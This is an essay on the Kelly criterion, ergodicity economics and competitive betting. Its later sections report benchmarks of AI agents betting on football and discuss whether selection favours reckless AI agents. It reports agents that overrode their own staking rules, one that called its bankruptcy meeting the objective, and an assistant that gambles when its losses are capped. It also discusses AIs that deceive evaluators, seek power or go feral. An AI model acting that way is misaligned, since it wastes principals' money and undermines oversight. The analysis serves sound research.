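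Dai also argued that the forecast depends on how one counts. Hanson had earlier embraced the self-indication assumption, under which a creature should reason as if it had been picked at random from all the creatures in all possible worlds. If the dollars in the table were creatures, one picked at random after 20 tosses would have a 95% chance of belonging to the reckless type. Over all possible worlds, rather than just a million, that chance keeps rising with every toss. After 40 tosses it is 99.7%, although the reckless type survives in only one world in 750 million.

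Hanson answered that his post was about financial prices, and that each of these states could contain the same number of people. This is a good answer for investors, because a rich world need not hold more observers than a poor one. It would not work for the reproducing populations in Dai's earlier example, where the winnings are additional creatures.

Hanson's forecast is also less secure when the reckless bet on separate coins in the same world. The lucky few are then in this world, rather than one nobody will ever see, and they own most of its wealth for about the first 27 tosses.

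### Ergodicity economics

A group of researchers around Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory thinks that economists have been using the wrong average. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann borrow "ergodic" from the physics of gases. They call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant over time and its average over a long enough period settles, with probability one, at that expected value. For an ergodic quantity, the average over many possible outcomes is also the average that one person will see over a long enough time.

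A player starts with $1 and bets on a fair coin. Heads adds 50 cents and tails takes away 40. If these amounts stay the same every round, his expected gain is 5 cents a round, and over a long game his average gain per round settles at the same figure. The change in wealth is therefore ergodic, so its expected value is a good guide to his long-run gain.

If the gamble compounds, heads multiplies wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. Starting from $1, expected wealth grows by 5% a round and reaches $131 after 100 rounds. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 0.9, so typical wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, to half a cent. Here the ergodic quantity is the change in the logarithm of wealth, whose average is the growth rate. Under the Kelly criterion, the player would stake only a quarter of his wealth each round and typically gain 0.6% a round.

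Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that rational people maximize the growth of their wealth over time, and that no utility function is needed to explain why they turn down some gambles with positive expected gains. Such people act as if they were risk-neutral when gains add up, and as if they had logarithmic utility when gains compound. On this view, their attitude to risk depends entirely on their circumstances, not their psychology.

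Peters and Gell-Mann accept that an expected value can matter to a large group that shares its resources, but they set this case aside because decision theory concerns individuals. The race between the two million agents shows that an expected value can describe a group's total even without sharing. The reckless agents shared nothing, and their total still followed the expected value for more than 20 tosses, though it could not have done so forever without sharing. Peters and Gell-Mann also say that their method offers little insight into one-off gambles, such as a bet just before the player dies.

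### What the critics say

The economists Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that Peters is wrong to say that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory ranks the options in a choice, even one that a single person makes only once. It weighs outcomes by their probabilities, and nobody has to receive the average, either over time or in parallel universes. Whenever people take a risk, they imagine consequences that never happen. In the economists' view, only Peters's own theory needs an assumption about ergodicity.

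They also give an example in which the higher growth rate is clearly the worse choice. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides his wealth by 1,000 every round, leaving him with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies it by ten, except that with a probability of one in 10,000 it divides it by a one followed by 200,000 zeros. B leaves him with $10 million more than 99.9% of the time. But the rare disaster is so extreme that B's growth rate is far lower. In powers of ten per round, A's is −3 and B's is

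0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000 ≈ −19.

Almost everyone would choose B, and they would be right to. The example is consistent with Kelly's theorem, because someone who stayed with B forever would eventually suffer the disaster and end up far behind someone who stayed with A. But the chance of a disaster reaches 50% only after almost 7,000 rounds, so the growth rate is a very poor guide to a choice over three rounds.

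Their more practical objection is that people care about more than their wealth at death. They spend along the way, avoid large temporary falls in income and need more money while raising children, and a single growth rate cannot account for these needs.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, makes the same complaint more sharply. For an investor choosing between shares and cash, the growth rate criterion prescribes the Kelly fraction, while expected utility theory prescribes that fraction divided by the investor's relative risk aversion. Toda accepts that this part of the theory is testable. But he argues that any competent doctoral student in economics could work out what standard theory predicts for a person who earns, spends and invests in youth, middle age and retirement. He expects little from the growth rate criterion on this problem, because he has seen little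 progress in the 12 years since Peters applied it to investment.

In markets where traders choose how much to save, a bettor with the highest growth rate per dollar staked can still lose to one who spends less, and a theory without spending cannot predict this. Calling ergodicity economics "pseudoscience" still seems too strong, because it makes a prediction that would be easy to refute. It predicts that the same person should be risk-neutral when gains add up and have a relative risk aversion of 1 when they compound.

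### Testing the prediction on people

Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) ran the first test, reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. They put 18 people in a brain scanner on two days and gave each person 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, at the start of each day. The participants first watched how nine abstract images changed their wealth. On one day, each image added or subtracted a fixed sum of up to 428 kroner, and on the other, each multiplied their wealth by a fixed factor from roughly a half to two.

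The participants then made 312 choices a day between pairs of gambles. Each gamble was a fair coin toss between two images. The participants did not see the results. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of each participant's chosen gambles at random and applied them to that participant's wealth.

The most likely value of relative risk aversion was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day, against predictions of 0 and 1. Every participant was more cautious on the multiplicative day. However, the estimates look more precise than some of the underlying choices. Only 25 of the 312 choices separated a risk-neutral player from one with logarithmic utility. In these, participants chose as the logarithmic player would 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time, close to chance, on the additive day.

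Doctor and colleagues, who saw an early version, objected that the analysis treated each choice as if it were the only one and paid out immediately. Participants received only the final sum, which depended on ten gambles and had an upper limit. The result of a series of multiplications is harder to predict than that of a series of additions, and people dislike odds they cannot judge. This could make participants more cautious on the multiplicative day even if they did not care about growth.

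Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, tried to remove these doubts. The team, which included Peters, registered the design and main analysis in advance and tested 58 people. This time participants saw their wealth on the screen, and it changed immediately after each of the 160 gambles they chose in a session. Their pay was proportional to their final wealth. The group estimates were 0.10 when gains added up and 1.06 when they compounded, and again all participants became more cautious under compounding. Those who were more cautious than others in one session also tended to be more cautious in the other, with a correlation of 0.44.

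Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, ran an experiment that asked people what they would choose. According to Skjold and colleagues, participants became more cautious under compounding only when they had to decide quickly.

Together these results make it fairly clear that people in the laboratory can adjust to compounding within minutes, but less clear that they do so because they want the fastest growth. Skjold and colleagues compare their prediction with the behavior of a person who applies the same attitude to risk to each choice separately. But someone with fixed logarithmic utility for the final payout could also look nearly risk-neutral in the additive session, because one gamble among 160 may matter little to the total. That would be ordinary expected utility theory applied to the whole session,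 as Doctor and colleagues had requested.

### Staying ahead of one rival

Neither side in this dispute considers people who care mainly about being richer than someone else. The Kelly player looks weak in a short contest where only being ahead matters. A rival who stakes 21% instead of 20% on the 60% coin will be ahead after one toss, by less than 1%, if the coin lands heads, which happens 60% of the time.

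Robert Bell and Thomas Cover showed in 1980 that a simple trick protects the Kelly player even in a single round. Before betting, he swaps each dollar for a random amount, equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $2. The exchange is fair because the amount averages $1. He then stakes the Kelly fraction as usual.

To see why it works, let R be the rival's wealth after the round divided by what the Kelly player would have had without the swap. The rival finishes ahead only if the random amount is below R, which has a probability of at most R/2. Breiman showed that the average of R is never more than one. The rival's chance of finishing ahead is therefore at most one half, whatever he does. If he stakes everything, R is 2/1.2 on heads and zero on tails, and his chance is

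0.6 × (2/1.2)/2 = 0.5.

The swap lowers the expected logarithm of the Kelly player's wealth by 0.31, as much as he gains from about 15 tosses at his usual growth rate. In a long game he would do better without the swap.

Being ahead is a crude goal because it treats a lead of one cent like a lead of a million dollars. In *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018) consider an investor who wants to maximize her expected share of the combined wealth of herself and a rival whose portfolio is fixed. Both can hold cash or an asset that doubles or halves with equal probability, for which the Kelly fraction is one half. The table shows her best holding of the risky asset over a single round, calculated from their formula.

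| Her share of the combined wealth at the start | If the rival holds 25% in the risky asset | If the rival holds 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 87% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 41% | 59% |

An investor who is poorer than her rival does the opposite of what he does, because she gains the most ground by winning when he loses. If she is richer, she moves her bet slightly toward his so that he cannot catch up when he is lucky. If the two start with equal wealth, she stays close to the Kelly fraction whatever he does.

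Caring about relative wealth does not lead investors to make ever larger bets. Lo and colleagues prove that an investor with this goal should bet no more than a rival who bets above the Kelly fraction, and no less than one who bets below it. If the rival bets exactly the Kelly fraction, so should she, which means that neither can gain by deviating alone. But in the same model, a poor investor whose rival bets less than the Kelly fraction should bet far more than it.

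In an endless game, any constant strategy with a higher growth rate than its rival's wins nearly everything, so many strategies eventually do as well as Kelly's against a rival who overbets.

### A single prize among many

An old conjecture holds that contests with many entrants and one prize, such as patent races and contests among males for the right to reproduce, favour risk-takers. In 1999 Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer studied how far evolution supports it.

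The coin example shows why the number of contestants matters. Suppose agents compete in groups, each betting on its own coin for five tosses, and only the richest in each group reproduces. An agent that stakes everything on each toss has a 7.8% chance of surviving, and if it does, it ends with $32. An agent that stakes a fifth of its money on each toss can end with at most $2.49.

A single reckless agent in a group of cautious ones therefore wins 7.8% of the time, which is more than its fair share of the prizes if the group has at least 13 members. A single cautious agent in a group of reckless ones wins only when all the others go broke. In a group of 13 this happens 38% of the time, so the cautious type spreads when rare. In a group of 100 it happens about once in 3,000 contests. With these numbers, caution does better in groups of fewer than 13, recklessness does better in groups of 50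 or more, and the two types coexist in between.

Longer contests help cautious agents. In a ten-toss contest, a reckless newcomer needs a group of at least 166 to win more than its share. Shared risk also helps cautious agents. If all members of a group bet on the same coin, the reckless agents all go broke 92% of the time, and a single cautious agent then takes the prize, however many reckless rivals it had.

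Fund managers compete in a similar kind of contest. One reader of Hanson's post pointed out that the money flowing into mutual and hedge funds rises more than proportionally with their returns relative to other funds, and inferred that managers have an incentive to accept bigger swings than the Kelly rule recommends.

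## How AI agents have managed money under risk of ruin

AI agents that bet or trade work with other people's money, and researchers have begun to test how well they manage it. Of these tests, KellyBench, which the company General Reasoning published in April 2026, is closest to the problem Kelly studied, because winnings and losses carry over from one bet to the next.

### A season of football bets

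Grady and colleagues had an AI agent bet on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. The agent started with £220, which they scaled up to £100,000 when reporting averages. On each of 120 matchdays it saw the fixtures and the odds, placed its bets and learned the results. It could bet on a home win, a draw or an away win, or on whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It had to place at least one bet every matchday, but the bet could be as small as a penny.

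The agent has match results and past odds since 1993, and detailed player statistics since 2008. It has no internet access and writes and runs its own programs to forecast matches. A season takes 500 to 1,000 steps, in which the agent runs code or uses a betting tool, and costs about $2,000 with a model like GPT-5.4.

After each matchday, the agent's reward is the change in the logarithm of its wealth. Maximizing its expected reward therefore maximizes its growth rate, and ruin gives it a reward of negative infinity.

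Five models played the season five times each: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The last column of the table compares their forecasts with the odds, using the forecasting score introduced earlier, averaged over bets. Higher values are worse.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ruined | Score minus the market's |
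|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

Every model lost money on average. Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. An investor who put £100,000 into each run would have got back about £1.37 million of the £2.5 million invested.

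Grady and colleagues rank the models by average return, which penalizes ruin less than their own logarithmic reward does. Gemini's one good run raises its average return by about 27 percentage points, but in an average of logarithms no good run can make up for a ruined one, because a ruined run scores minus infinity. Only GPT-5.4 and Claude have a finite average logarithm.

The averages also depend heavily on luck. An article in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, *첨단 AI 모델들이 프리미어리그 경기에 베팅했더니···“모두 손실”*, gives figures from the first version of the test, which had only three runs per model. GPT-5.4 lost 13.6% on average and Gemini 43.3%, while Claude lost about as much as in the later version. Claude and GPT-5.4 swapped ranks in the later version, where the difference between them is not statistically significant.

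### Kelly code that never ran

Nearly all the models discussed Kelly staking in their reasoning, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent used no principled rule to set its stakes, and in seven it wrote code for the Kelly formula but never called it.

The most expensive example was an accident. In one run, Kimi K2.5 had built a forecasting model and a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly fraction. Then it began to garble its commands, and about fifty in a row did nothing. One garbled command still counted as a valid bet and put £251, 98% of the agent's money, on Burnley against Luton. The agent was about 16% ahead for the season when it placed the bet, and it ended the run bankrupt. Its attitude to risk does not explain this bet, and a staking rule could have prevented it only if built into the betting tool, for example as a limit on any single stake.

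Other agents went broke in more familiar ways. One Gemini run staked a flat £10 on each bet, so its starting money covered only 22 bets. A bettor with no edge who keeps staking a fixed amount is certain to go broke eventually. The agent described its bankruptcy as having met the objective. Another Gemini run staked 38% of its money across 13 bets on the second matchday and never recovered. A second Kimi run overrode its own Kelly calculation and staked all its remaining money on its last bet.

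The Kelly formula did not protect an agent whose probabilities were wrong. On the opening day, newly promoted Burnley played the champions, Manchester City. The odds implied that Burnley had at most a 12.5% chance of winning, but one Claude run's model estimated 40.1%. At those odds, the Kelly stake for a 40.1% chance is 32% of the bankroll. Claude staked a quarter of that, £17, but if the odds were accurate it should have staked nothing. It also bet £11 on a draw and on a low-scoring match, lost all three bets, and ended the day with £192. A GLM-5 run that also staked a quarter of the Kelly fraction went bankrupt on the 76th matchday.

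The agents were prone to misjudge the promoted teams because their data contained little about them. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent found no general way of handling such teams, even when it noticed the problem. One GLM-5 agent recognized that its apparent edge on Luton came from an error in its model and stopped betting on Luton's matches, but it kept betting on the other two promoted teams.

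Some agents learned from their losses. The Claude agent that had backed Burnley rebuilt its model to blend its own forecasts with the bookmaker's odds, much as Benter had done in Hong Kong, and recovered from £135 to £219. A GPT-5.4 agent compared its forecasts with the odds, found the odds slightly more accurate, and bet a penny at a time for 60% of the matchdays. Agents lost 11% on average in runs where they kept adapting and 70% in runs where they never adapted. The better models also adapted most, so adapting may explain only part of this gap.

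### The most profitable run

The run with the highest return in the whole test shows that a good result is weak evidence of skill. A GPT-5.4 agent staked 8% of its money on each bet and had £496 at its peak, then lost ten bets in a row. By the time it bet £8.64 on Arsenal against Aston Villa at decimal odds of 10, it must have had only about £108 left, a drawdown of 78%. That bet won and returned £86.40, and the run finished at about £295, up 34%. If the bet had lost and the agent's money had then changed by the same percentages, the run would have ended almost 30% down.

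Claude's most profitable run, which made 21.5%, similarly combined a flawed model with small stakes. Claude's tests on past seasons had shown a return of 9,858% because a programming error let the model learn from the results it was supposed to predict. The small stakes kept this error from doing much harm.

### What an agent without an edge should do

The bookmaker's odds included a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor who knew nothing more than the odds would lose about 5p of every pound he staked, and his Kelly stake would be zero. Suppose he makes 115 bets, GPT-5.4's average, each with an even chance of winning 90p per pound staked. By the end of the season he typically loses 6% of his money if he stakes 1% of it each time, 34% if he stakes 5%, and 96% if he stakes 20%.

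The agents were in a worse position than this bettor, because their forecasts were less accurate than the odds and they bet where the two differed. For a full Kelly bettor at odds without a margin, the growth rate per bet is the market's score minus his own. If his score is 0.016 worse than the market's, he loses about 1.6% of his money per bet, and after 115 such bets he will typically have lost more than four fifths of it. GPT-5.4 lost only 7.9% because it usually staked less than full Kelly.

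An agent that staked one penny every matchday could have lost at most £1.20 of its £220, about half a percent, and would have beaten the average of all five models. KellyBench is therefore a poor test of whether caution helps. When every bet loses money on average, staking less is always better, so the results don't distinguish an agent that sizes its bets well from one that is merely timid. If the agents had a real edge, the penny bettor would fall behind.

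Grady and colleagues also asked whether anyone could have made money. A person with two years' experience of football models spent a week trying about 260 features, kept fewer than ten, and made 5.1% on 39 bets. By that person's own probabilities, such a set of bets would lose money 38% of the time. A deep-learning researcher new to betting lost 4.3%. A standard football model from the 1990s lost 15.4%. Grady and colleagues write in one place that this model beat all five AI models, but by their own figures it beat only three.

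They think the agents could have done much better with the same data. Experts from betting funds drew up a 52-point list of what a sophisticated strategy would include. Claude earned 26.5% of the points, the highest share of any model, and the experienced human earned 73.1%. When three further Claude runs could read the list, their share rose to 55% and their average loss shrank to 0.7%, which is still only about where the penny bettor would have finished. The lowest-scoring runs went bankrupt 55% of the time, against 8% for the highest-scoring runs, but some of this link is built in because the list awards points for sensible staking.

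The season ended before the agents' training data did, so they may have remembered some results. GPT-5.4 recalled in its reasoning that Manchester City had won that opening match 3–0. Grady and colleagues had told the agents to follow fixed rules instead of intuition, and found no sign that any agent cheated. Remembering results would have helped the agents, so it can't explain their losses unless a model deliberately hid what it knew, which Grady and colleagues consider unlikely.

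The test also includes nothing like market selection. Each agent bets alone against fixed odds that its bets don't move, and successful agents are not copied or given more money to manage. The ruined agents failed because they forecast badly or lost control of their stakes, not because they aimed for more than the others. All 25 runs cover the same season, so the five models faced the same upsets.

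### A hundred dollars a match

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok on all 104 matches of the tournament, whose results the models could not have memorized. About a day before each match, every assistant searched the web, gave its probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and staked up to $100 of virtual money.

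| Bettor | Bets | Average stake | Bets won | Return on money staked | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 73 | $21 | 33% | −18.1% | −$275 |
| ChatGPT | 55 | $27 | 51% | +8.0% | +$118 |
| Gemini | 103 | $84 | 63% | +3.7% | +$322 |
| Grok | 104 | $61 | 67% | +10.3% | +$650 |
| $100 on every favourite | 104 | $100 | 68% | +10.0% | +$1,041 |

The four assistants picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and none forecast better than the betting market. Their returns differed because they staked different amounts and bet against the odds at different rates. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast but went against them in 58% of its bets, losing 24% of the money it staked on those bets. Grok made 33% on its only five bets against the odds, although Ding and colleagues write that betting against the market lost money for all four assistants.

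The assistants got a fresh $100 for each match, so a loss never reduced what they could stake on the next, and they could not go broke. They were like Kelly's gambler who is given one dollar to bet each week, so Gemini's average stake of $84 was not reckless under these rules.

The same habit would have been disastrous with a single bankroll. Gemini's record is roughly equivalent to a bet that wins 63% of the time and makes a profit of 64 cents per dollar staked, for which the Kelly fraction is about 6%. A bettor who staked 84% of his money each time would typically lose a third of it per match and have almost nothing after a dozen matches, even though every bet was in his favour. A model that has learned its staking habits in one kind of task may carry them into the other.

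Ding and colleagues describe Grok's stakes as similar to Kelly stakes because they were larger when Grok was more confident (correlation 0.85). But the Kelly stake depends on the bettor's edge over the odds, not on confidence alone, and Grok's stakes were only weakly correlated with the edge it claimed (0.13).

Betting heavily on favourites happened to work in this tournament. Teams whose odds implied about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time, which explains how the simplest strategy in the table beat every assistant. The ranking might well be different over another 104 matches, and Ding and colleagues warn against reading much into it.

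Other researchers have had language models trade shares, cryptocurrencies and options. StockBench covers several months of stock trading, and AI-Trader follows live markets. Grady and colleagues chose football over finance partly because it is hard to reconstruct what a trader could have known on a given day without including later news. A football season also provides hundreds of similar bets, which gives an agent a better chance to discover that it has no real edge. These advantages don't make football a good stand-in for markets where an agent's own trades move prices.

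### When an empty budget ends the game

KellyBench rewards an agent for the logarithm of its wealth, but most people who use an agent would probably tell it to earn as much as possible. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what a perfectly rational agent does with that instruction if it has to stop when its budget runs out.

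In their model the agent has a budget and a fixed number of rounds. Each round it chooses an action with a random payoff, which changes the budget. If a loss is larger than the budget, the agent loses only what it has, and the game ends. The agent is risk-neutral, so it wants the largest expected total. The value of having a budget b with some rounds left is

v(b) = expected payoff this round, with losses capped at b, + expected value of next round's budget,

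where a budget of zero has no value.

Capping losses at the budget makes risky actions more attractive, because someone else bears any loss beyond it. But the prospect of ruin makes them less attractive, because a ruined agent forgoes everything it could have earned later. Which effect is stronger depends on the size of the budget and the number of rounds remaining.

One example has a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so the gold coin pays nothing on average. A player starts with $1 and plays the best strategy after the first round.

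| Rounds | Expected final wealth if he starts with silver | If he starts with gold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

With one round left, he could lose one dollar or win ten, so he picks gold. With ten rounds left, ruin would also cost him the nine dollars he could safely earn in later rounds, so he picks silver. If he had $100 and three rounds left, he could cover any loss himself, and gold would have no advantage.

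Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove versions of this for many such games. An agent with a large enough budget takes the action with the highest average payoff. An agent with a small budget and a long future tends to choose whatever is most likely to keep it in the game, even if that earns less. Near the end, it ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. These agents have no built-in preference for risk or safety, but the same agent can switch between cautious and risky behaviour as its budget shrinks and its time runs out.

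This differs from Dutta and Radner's firm, whose owner becomes more careful when cash is nearly gone. That owner has no final round, and the firm's cash moves too smoothly to fall below zero, so no one else is left with an unpaid loss.

### Whose loss it is

This becomes a problem when the agent works for a principal, who has to pay the rest of the loss. Because the principal owes the whole $10 when the gold coin loses, he earns nothing from it on average, compared with $1 from the silver coin. So with one round left he wants silver, while his agent prefers gold.

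In another example, an AI assistant tries to keep a person satisfied and knows that the person will end the conversation if satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, which adds 1 point. It can give a moderate answer, which adds 10 points 90% of the time and subtracts 20 otherwise. Or it can give an extreme answer, which adds 10 points 95% of the time and subtracts 100 otherwise. The moderate answer is best for the person, with an average of 7 points against 4.5 for the extreme one. But if satisfaction is 10 and only one round remains, the assistant can lose no more than 10 points. The moderate answer then averages 8 points for the assistant, and the extreme answer averages 9.

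Punishing the bad outcome more severely does not help here, because the assistant loses only its 10 points whether the penalty for a failed extreme answer is 100 points or a million. The principal has to make a safe action more attractive instead, so asking for detail would have to earn more than 9 points. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that such a fix is always possible if some action never leads to any of the outcomes that the harmful action can produce. If no such action exists, there may be no fix that works through rewards. A principal can also make the agent plan further ahead, since an agent with more to lose in the future takes fewer risks.

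The analysis assumes that agents know all the probabilities and calculate perfectly, and the KellyBench agents came nowhere near this. The analysis matters most for agents that can lose more than they hold, for example by borrowing or signing contracts. KellyBench agents could stake only money they had, so they could not leave unpaid debts.

### The coin game with language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models from 2024 and 2025 on the coin game. The prompt gave each model $1 and told it to maximize its expected return. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. With three rounds, the two models that answer without lengthy reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, still chose silver. The three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold when encouraged to reason for as long as they needed, and silver when told to reason as little as possible.

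Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration without statistical weight. They read it as a sign that better reasoning makes a model more aware of the cap on its losses. The answers fit that reading, but they provide little evidence about whether the models like risk, because the prompt specified the goal and the reasoning models calculated what followed from it.

The prompt also left unclear whether a player with $1 who lost would still owe the other $9. It specified only that a loser would have to pay $10 and that the game would stop if the money ran out. Gemini 2.0 Flash assumed that the player would owe the rest and wrote that a loss would leave it with minus $9. On that assumption silver is the right choice, since three silver coins end at $4, while starting with gold and then playing safe ends at $2 on average. The o3 model assumed that the debt would vanish, which makes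 gold the right choice. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from their assumptions about debt, which people who instruct an agent to make as much money as it can usually don't address either.

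## Are reckless, expansionist AI agents fitter than bounded ones?

People who tell an AI agent to earn as much as it can seldom say how much it may risk. If many such agents compete for years, the reckless ones might crowd out the rest. The case for expecting this has three premises:

1. Competition selects AI agents by how fast they gain resources.
2. Agents with open-ended goals stake more than agents with bounded goals.
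3. Agents that stake more gain resources faster.

The obvious reply is that agents that stake too much go broke. That reply has premises of its own:

4. An agent bears its own losses.
5. Agents of the same kind tend to fail together, so the kind cannot survive on the luck of a few members.
6. The contest lasts long enough for ruin to catch up with the reckless.

### Who does the selecting

The best-known argument that AI agents face natural selection comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. In 2023 he applied Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine?*. The conditions are that individuals differ, some reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the traits that led to more reproduction. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions, since there are many different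 systems and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever agents beat their rivals. Because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects those agents to deceive people, seek power and have weak moral constraints.

None of this concerns the size of bets. An agent can be thoroughly selfish and still stake a fifth of its money.

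Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dogs do too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and in many breeds they have favoured meek dogs and killed aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Selection tends to produce selfishness only where nobody guides it. People still decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, so these systems are more like domestic animals than wild ones. They may still be dangerous, since some people breed fighting dogs and an army may want an AI that is good at killing.

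Boudry and Friederich argue that a competitive market need not produce dangerous agents that nobody wants, and they use aviation as their example. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insist on it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has so many uses and even its makers understand little of what happens inside it.

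The comparison with airlines is weaker for agents that manage money, because passengers notice crashes but investors mostly notice returns, and a reckless agent's returns look excellent until it fails. A company that copies its richest agents can therefore select for recklessness without meaning to. Suppose it gives $100 each to a thousand trading agents, and each agent bets on its own coin, which wins 60% of the time. Half of the agents stake everything on every toss, and half stake a fifth of their money. After ten tosses the company keeps the richest agent and copies it. There is a 95% chance that it has picked an all-in agent, and each copy of that agent then has a 99.4% chance of going broke in the next ten tosses.

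Owners of AI agents could check for recklessness by running each agent through a thousand simulated games before using it. An all-in agent would go broke in about 994 of them. Nobody can rerun a human trader's career like this, so recklessness is easier to detect in AI agents than in human traders, if owners look for it.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a future in which AIs design their successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. In this model, success need not increase from one generation to the next, but it converges to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself. If deceiving human evaluators gets an AI more computing power than its real ability alone would, selection increases both ability and deception. Harris therefore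 suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria rather than by human judgment. This might help against deception, but an objective criterion can still favor reckless agents, as profit over ten tosses favors the all-in agent.

Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks about feral AIs. If AIs copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing power, selection could make them as selfish as wild animals. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry sees no sign that this will happen soon. He returned to the subject in 2026 in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, after Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper that also distinguishes breeding from selection in an open environment. The three researchers think evolving AI might become dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks such evolution is further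 off than they suggest.

A feral agent would have to pay for the computers it ran on, so selection by resources would act on it most strongly. But recklessness would also harm it most, because it would have no owner to cover its losses. Agents that people own can survive reckless bets more easily, but people can also remove them for any reason.

### What an open-ended goal implies about stakes

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and each dollar buys one. If it cares only about the expected number, it is also risk-neutral about money, so it stakes everything on the 60% coin, which leads to ruin. If it values the logarithm of the number, its goal is still open-ended, but it stakes only a fifth of its money and avoids ruin.

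The stake also depends on how many more paperclips extra money buys. If wire becomes so expensive that the number of paperclips grows only with the square root of the money spent, an AI that cares about the expected number of paperclips has a relative risk aversion of one half about money. It stakes 38% of its wealth on the coin, and its wealth grows by only 0.1% a toss.

Even an agent that is risk-neutral about money may have reason to be careful if the total it can win is limited and it has plenty of time, as in Haghani and Dewey's capped coin game. The resources within an AI's reach are limited too. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it next month has little time, so it loses little by gambling now.

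Developers may also be able to influence an AI's attitude to risk directly, as the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026). If training made the risk-neutral paperclip maker cautious about money, they argue, it would have to stop acting on its goals, have false beliefs about what money buys, or stop valuing paperclips in a risk-neutral way. The first two would hurt its performance in the rest of its training, so they conjecture that its values would change.

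In early experiments, language models that learned caution from small gambles largely, though imperfectly, kept it for enormous ones. Nobody can safely test whether that caution would hold if a model had a real chance to seize power, but the experiments make it less plausible that a capable agent must be risk-neutral, whatever its goals.

### What growth rewards

Staking more than the Kelly fraction slows an agent's growth. The intuition that open-ended goals help is still partly right, because an agent that always wants more has no reason to stop reinvesting.

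Suppose one agent stakes half the Kelly fraction on the 60% coin and reinvests everything, while another stakes the full Kelly fraction but pays out 1% of its wealth after each toss. The first agent's wealth typically grows by 1.5% a toss and the second's by 1.0%. After 1,000 tosses the first is typically about 140 times as rich, despite taking smaller risks, because it reinvests everything.

Wanting more would not have saved KellyBench's ruined agents, because it does nothing to improve an agent's forecasts or its control over its stakes.

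### Who pays when an agent fails

Ruin deters or removes an agent only if the agent loses something when its bets fail. Suppose an investor stakes $100 on each toss of a coin, at even money, through an agent that keeps a fifth of every win and pays nothing towards a loss. If the coin lands heads only 40% of the time, the agent expects to earn $8 a toss while the investor expects to lose $28. An investor with $10,000 would go broke after about 360 tosses on average, by which time the agent would have collected about $2,900. The agent would expect to earn twice as much per toss if it persuaded the investor to double the stakes.

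Limited liability has a similar effect, as in Jarne Ornia and colleagues' example of the agent with $1 that prefers the coin on which it could lose $10. In both cases someone bears the losses, and selection then acts on the people who supply the money. Investors who keep backing such agents run out of capital, but reckless agents can prosper for as long as new investors keep arriving.

Restarts keep reckless agents in the population but do little to make them rich. Suppose an all-in agent receives a fresh $100 every time it goes broke on the 60% coin. After 100 tosses it typically has only $200, because every tail sends it back to $100. A Kelly bettor that starts with $100 and gets no restarts typically has $749. A reckless agent gets rich only if it can set aside some of its winnings before the next bet.

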